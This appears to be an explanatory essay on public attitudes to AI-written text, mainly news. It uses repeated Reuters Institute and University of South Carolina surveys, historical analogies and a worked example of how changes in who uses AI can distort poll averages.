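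According to Pessimists Archive, an 1898 article argued that people would accept typed letters just as they had accepted gummed envelopes. They did, but the comparison gave no indication that the change would take more than sixty years or that condolence notes would remain an exception.

It is just as easy to choose examples that ended badly. Google began selling Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, to selected American customers in 2013. Some bars and cinemas banned it, people called its wearers "glassholes", and Google stopped selling that version in early 2015. For several years it was a standard example of a technology rejected by society. Meta has since sold millions of camera glasses, although many people still dislike being filmed by them.

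Norms can also move from acceptance to rejection. Smoking in offices and restaurants was normal for much of the twentieth century, and someone studying it in 1955 would have classed it as accepted, but many countries now forbid it.

Researchers could run a fairer study by taking every new device or practice that etiquette columns complained about between, say, 1880 and 1980, and recording what people thought of each one 10, 30 and 50 years later. This sample would miss practices that nobody wrote about, but it would include the ones that never became accepted. It would also show how often people accepted a practice only on some condition, which a list of famous successes leaves out.

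## Are attitudes to AI writing settling?

In six countries, the share of people who use generative AI every week nearly tripled between 2024 and 2026, but the share comfortable with news made entirely by AI stayed at 12%. Comfort with news made entirely by people rose. Most surveys of AI writing were run only once, so they can't show such trends. The few that were repeated mostly concern news, so there is little evidence of how readers' views of AI fiction are changing.

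### Comfort with AI-made news since 2024

Generative AI means programs that produce text, images or other media, including chatbots built on language models. YouGov surveys people about generative AI every year for the Reuters Institute, with about 2,000 respondents each in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The third survey, in August and September 2026, added Australia, Finland and Norway. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) compares its results with those of the first two.

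| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Use generative AI daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Comfortable with news made entirely by AI | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Comfortable with news made entirely by people | 58% | 62% | 67% |
| Gap in comfort, in percentage points | 46 | 50 | 55 |

Coats (2026) notes in *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds* that the share of people comfortable with AI-generated news has stayed at 12% since 2024. Comfort with human journalism rose, and this alone widened the gap between the two. Seeing more AI text elsewhere may have made people value reporters more.

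The figure for AI-made news also has little room to fall. It includes only people who are very or somewhat comfortable, so many of the other 88% could have gone from slightly to very uncomfortable without changing it.

The rise to 67% is less certain than the earlier rise to 62%, because the 2026 average may include the three new countries. If it does, and comfort in the original six stayed at 62%, the new countries would have to average 77%. That is high, but not impossible in countries such as Finland and Norway, where trust in news is strong. The 2024 and 2025 surveys covered the same six countries, so the earlier rise doesn't have this problem.

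Only 62% of respondents are comfortable with news made entirely by people. The rest are neutral, unsure or uncomfortable, and some of them presumably distrust journalists in general. The realistic maximum for comfort with any kind of AI involvement is therefore closer to 62% than to 100%.

In 2025, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 43% with news made mostly by a person with some help from AI. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 19% were comfortable with news made mostly by AI with human oversight in 2026. The Reuters Institute treats differences of two points or less as too small to interpret, so this is not evidence of a decline.

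### Using AI without wanting it in the newspaper

Most of the growth in AI use has been outside news. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that the share of people who use AI to get information rose from 11% in 2024 to 38% in 2026, while the share who use it for news rose only from 3% to 9%. The *Digital News Report 2026*, a separate and larger annual survey from the Reuters Institute, also found that news was still a niche use. In the 2025 edition, about 7% of people across 48 markets got news from a chatbot each week.

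Across the nine countries, 72% of people who used AI for news trusted its answers, a similar share to those who used it for factual questions (75%) and advice (76%). These figures exclude people who stopped using AI for these purposes because they distrusted its answers, so they don't show how the rest of the public would feel.

People were also using AI mainly for convenience. Asked why they used it, 64% chose faster and easier answers, while only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Joan, the dental receptionist, might ask a chatbot why her bus route has changed because she wants an answer in ten seconds, but she could still expect her local newspaper to send somebody to the council meeting. Getting used to the chatbot would not necessarily change what she expects of the paper.

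People may also have had few new experiences of AI-made journalism that could change their minds. In 2025, 28% saw labels about AI in the news at least weekly. In 2026, 24% had seen one in the past week. The questions and countries differ too much to establish a fall, but there is no sign that people saw more labelled AI journalism as chatbot use grew. The share who had seen a bullet-point AI summary on a news site was about the same in both years (19% and 20%).

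If newsrooms start labelling much more AI text, the 12% could therefore rise or fall. Readers might find the articles fine, or they might come to associate the label with articles they disliked.

### Have attitudes split by task?

AI proofreading and translation could plausibly become ordinary while AI authorship remains controversial. If this is happening, comfort with AI proofreading and translation should be rising, while comfort with AI authorship should be flat or falling.

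Comfort depends heavily on the task. In 2025, it was 55% for AI proofreading and 53% for AI translation, far higher than for artificial presenters or authors. Comfort with proofreading may not rise much further, since it was already close to the 62% for news made entirely by people.

But this pattern was already present in 2024, and the Reuters Institute found very similar percentages a year later. The one exception it mentions is headline writing, which rose from 38% to 41%. Writing a headline is a small piece of authorship, so even this modest change doesn't fit the prediction well. Attitudes differed by task in both years, but the differences did not grow.

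Beliefs about how journalists use AI changed more than people's comfort with it, which mostly stayed the same. The share who thought journalists always or often used AI to correct spelling and grammar rose from 43% to 51%, and the equivalent share rose by at least three points for every other task in the survey. In Bicchieri's terms, these are beliefs about the descriptive norm. Learning that a practice is common evidently doesn't make readers comfortable with it immediately.

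Doubts about whether journalists check AI output may help explain why human oversight reassures so few people. In 2025, only 33% thought that journalists always or often did so before publishing, about the same as a year earlier. Among people who strongly trusted the news, 57% thought so, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrusted it.

In Denmark, belief in such checks rose by six points, possibly because Danish publishers had advertised their responsible use of AI. Yet the gap between Danes' comfort with human-made news and with AI-made news was still especially wide. Either people need longer to be reassured, or many Danes object to AI-made news for reasons other than accuracy.

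Readers' comfort with AI depends on the article's subject as well as the task. In 2024, people were more comfortable with AI in coverage of arts and lifestyle than of politics and international affairs. Abu-Fadel reports that discomfort in 2026 was especially high for commentary and opinion. One would expect this if readers want a columnist's testimony, since nobody holds an AI-generated opinion.

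### Why general opinions of AI are a poor substitute

Many more surveys repeat questions about AI in general than about AI text. The general surveys are weak evidence of how attitudes to AI writing are changing, because they cover a broader subject and their results conflict.

The Reuters Institute found that the share of Americans who expected generative AI to make society better fell by six points between 2024 and 2025, while the share who expected it to make society worse rose by seven. But the University of South Carolina surveyed Americans four times between mid-2024 and December 2025 and found that positive views of AI's effect on society increased, reaching a majority by the end.

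The two series used different questions and samples, and the South Carolina series continued for several months longer. Both could be accurate if, for example, Americans increasingly liked what AI was doing but worried more about what it would do next. The six-country figure for comfort with AI-made news didn't change.

Opinions of AI in general can also change for reasons unrelated to reading. The University of South Carolina found that the public's main concern about AI was job loss. A warehouse worker who starts to worry about automation doesn't necessarily care more about whether a person or AI wrote a sports report.

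In the more relevant South Carolina results on journalism, Americans mostly thought that AI was influencing journalism for the better, but a large majority believed that replacing journalists with AI would lower the quality of journalism and increase polarisation. A clear majority also wanted a law or other rule requiring news organisations to disclose when AI had produced or edited content. These views are compatible if people are happy for reporters to use AI but don't want it to replace them.

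The university describes late 2025 as a "moment of normalization", which fits people's use of AI better than their opinions of it. The share of non-users had fallen steadily over the four surveys, but only 34% had high confidence in AI tools, and more people than before had strong views about AI in journalism. Neutral answers about AI's effect on society became rarer, while negative ones persisted. Programmers' opinions changed similarly in 2026, when favourable and unfavourable views both rose slightly.

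Fewer neutral answers show that people are making up their minds about AI writing. They may come to agree, or they may split into two camps and continue the dispute.

### Why today's users don't predict tomorrow's public

In the *Digital News Report 2026*, chatbot users were much more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots. To predict from this that overall trust will approach the users' level as everyone starts using chatbots, we would have to assume that using a chatbot creates the trust and that future users will respond as current users did.

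This can be misleading. Suppose a pollster asks all 100 adults in a town twice whether they approve of AI-written articles, and the number who use AI rises from 30 to 60 between the two polls.

| | First poll | Second poll |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve | 18 of 30 (60%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Non-users who approve | 14 of 70 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| All adults who approve | 32 of 100 (32%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

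Approval fell among users and among non-users, yet it rose in the town as a whole. The overall figure is an average of the two groups, weighted by their sizes:

*overall approval = share who use AI × approval among users + share who don't × approval among non-users*

Overall approval is 32% in the first poll (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%) and 36% in the second (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15%). It rises despite the fall within each group because users, who are still much more approving than non-users, now make up a larger part of the town.

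These results are possible even if nobody in the town has turned against AI. Suppose that the original 30 users keep their opinions, so 18 of them still approve. Thirty non-users then start using AI. Eight of them already approved, and using it wins over four more, so 30 of the 60 users now approve. Only six of the remaining 40 non-users approve, because the other eight who did have become users. Four people have changed their minds, all in AI's favour, but approval among users has fallen from 60% to 50%. A journalist who looked only at users could report that they were losing faith in AI.

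The same table could also describe a town where many more users were disappointed. Six of the original users might have stopped approving while ten of the newcomers came to approve, and the totals would be identical. The pollster would have to question the same people twice to tell these cases apart.

A forecast based on the first poll would have been wrong in either case. With approval held at 60% among users and 20% among non-users, it would have predicted that 44% of the town would approve once 60 people used AI. Actual approval was 36%, because the newcomers were less enthusiastic than the people who started before them.

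This reasoning allows a rough test with the Reuters Institute's figures. Weekly use rose by 33 points between 2024 and 2026. If becoming a weekly user had made people 20 points more likely to be comfortable with fully AI-made news, average comfort should have risen by about seven points (0.33 × 20). It didn't rise at all. Even if comfort rose by two points undetected, the average effect of becoming a weekly user was probably no more than about six points. It could have been larger only if something else, such as reading more bad AI articles, made people less comfortable at the same time.

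The University of South Carolina reports that non-users cited lack of trust as a reason for not using AI twice as often as they had a year earlier. Some of that increase could have occurred without anyone becoming more distrustful, because when less sceptical people start using AI, sceptics make up a larger share of the remaining non-users.

The fall in the number of non-users can't fully explain why the share of sceptics among them doubled. If the number of sceptics had stayed the same, the number of non-users would have had to halve. In December 2025, 48% of adults had not used AI for work or study, so 96% would have had to be non-users a year earlier. But the Reuters Institute found that 31% of Americans were already using generative AI every week in 2024. Some non-users must therefore have become more distrustful, or at least more willing to give distrust as their reason for not using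 AI.

Age differences are no better at predicting future attitudes. Younger people tend to be more comfortable with AI-made news, but generations replace one another slowly. If one adult in 60 were replaced each year by a young person who was 20 percentage points more likely to be comfortable with it, the share of adults who are comfortable would rise by only a third of a percentage point a year, even if young people kept their views as they aged.

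### Signs of acceptance, conditions or rejection

Attitudes to AI writing could settle into acceptance, conditional acceptance, or lasting rejection. Each outcome would produce a different pattern in repeated surveys and experiments.

| Measure | Acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Lasting rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with text made entirely by AI | Rises towards the level for human work | Stays low where authorship matters | Stays low or falls |
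| Comfort with human work that AI helped with | Rises | Rises towards the level for unaided work | Stays well below it or falls |
| Comfort with AI proofreading and translation | High | High | Falls, as any use becomes suspect |
| Demand for labels | Fades for all uses | Fades for minor uses only | Stays high, and many people want AI kept out altogether |
| Effect of an AI label in experiments | Shrinks for all kinds of text | Shrinks for routine text but not for personal or creative text | Persists for all kinds, even among frequent users |

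The surveys show no movement towards outright acceptance of AI-made news. The share of respondents comfortable with it has stayed at 12% over two years, even as the models improved greatly and millions of people began using them. In experiments on creative writing, the penalty for labelling a text as AI-written also persisted over about two years.

Low comfort with fully AI-made news is consistent with both of the other outcomes. But comfort varies by task, which favours conditional acceptance: people are almost as comfortable with AI correcting an article as with journalism that involves no AI. South Carolina's surveys also favour conditional acceptance, since people approved of AI's influence on journalism but not of replacing journalists.

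News readers seem to accept AI only if a person does most of the work. A promise of human oversight, which publishers often emphasise, raised comfort much less. But in 2025, comfort with human-led news made with AI's help was still 19 points lower than comfort with news made without AI, so many people have not accepted even this use of AI. In February 2026, almost half of Britons wanted to know when AI had been used for proofreading, so the demand for labels hasn't clearly faded for minor uses.

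In 2025, 43% of people surveyed were comfortable with human-led news made with AI help, and 12% with news made entirely by AI. The first figure is the most useful one to follow. If it rises towards the figure for human-made news while the second stays the same, readers will be settling on accepting AI as an assistant but not as an author. If it falls, more readers will be rejecting AI assistance as well as AI authorship.

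Two years of steady answers is too short a record to show that attitudes have settled. A survey in the 1890s might have found equally stable disapproval of typed personal letters, decades before people changed their minds. The average can also stay constant while individuals change their minds, if some people come to accept AI-made news as others turn against it.

No comparable series tracks readers' attitudes to AI in fiction. The next Gotham Ghostwriters results will cover people who write for a living, and YouGov's repeated question about writing with AI measures use, so neither will show whether the share of readers who say they would find an AI-written novel less fulfilling is rising or falling. YouGov could start to track this by repeating its American books poll every year with the same wording and adding separate questions about novels proofread, translated and written by AI.
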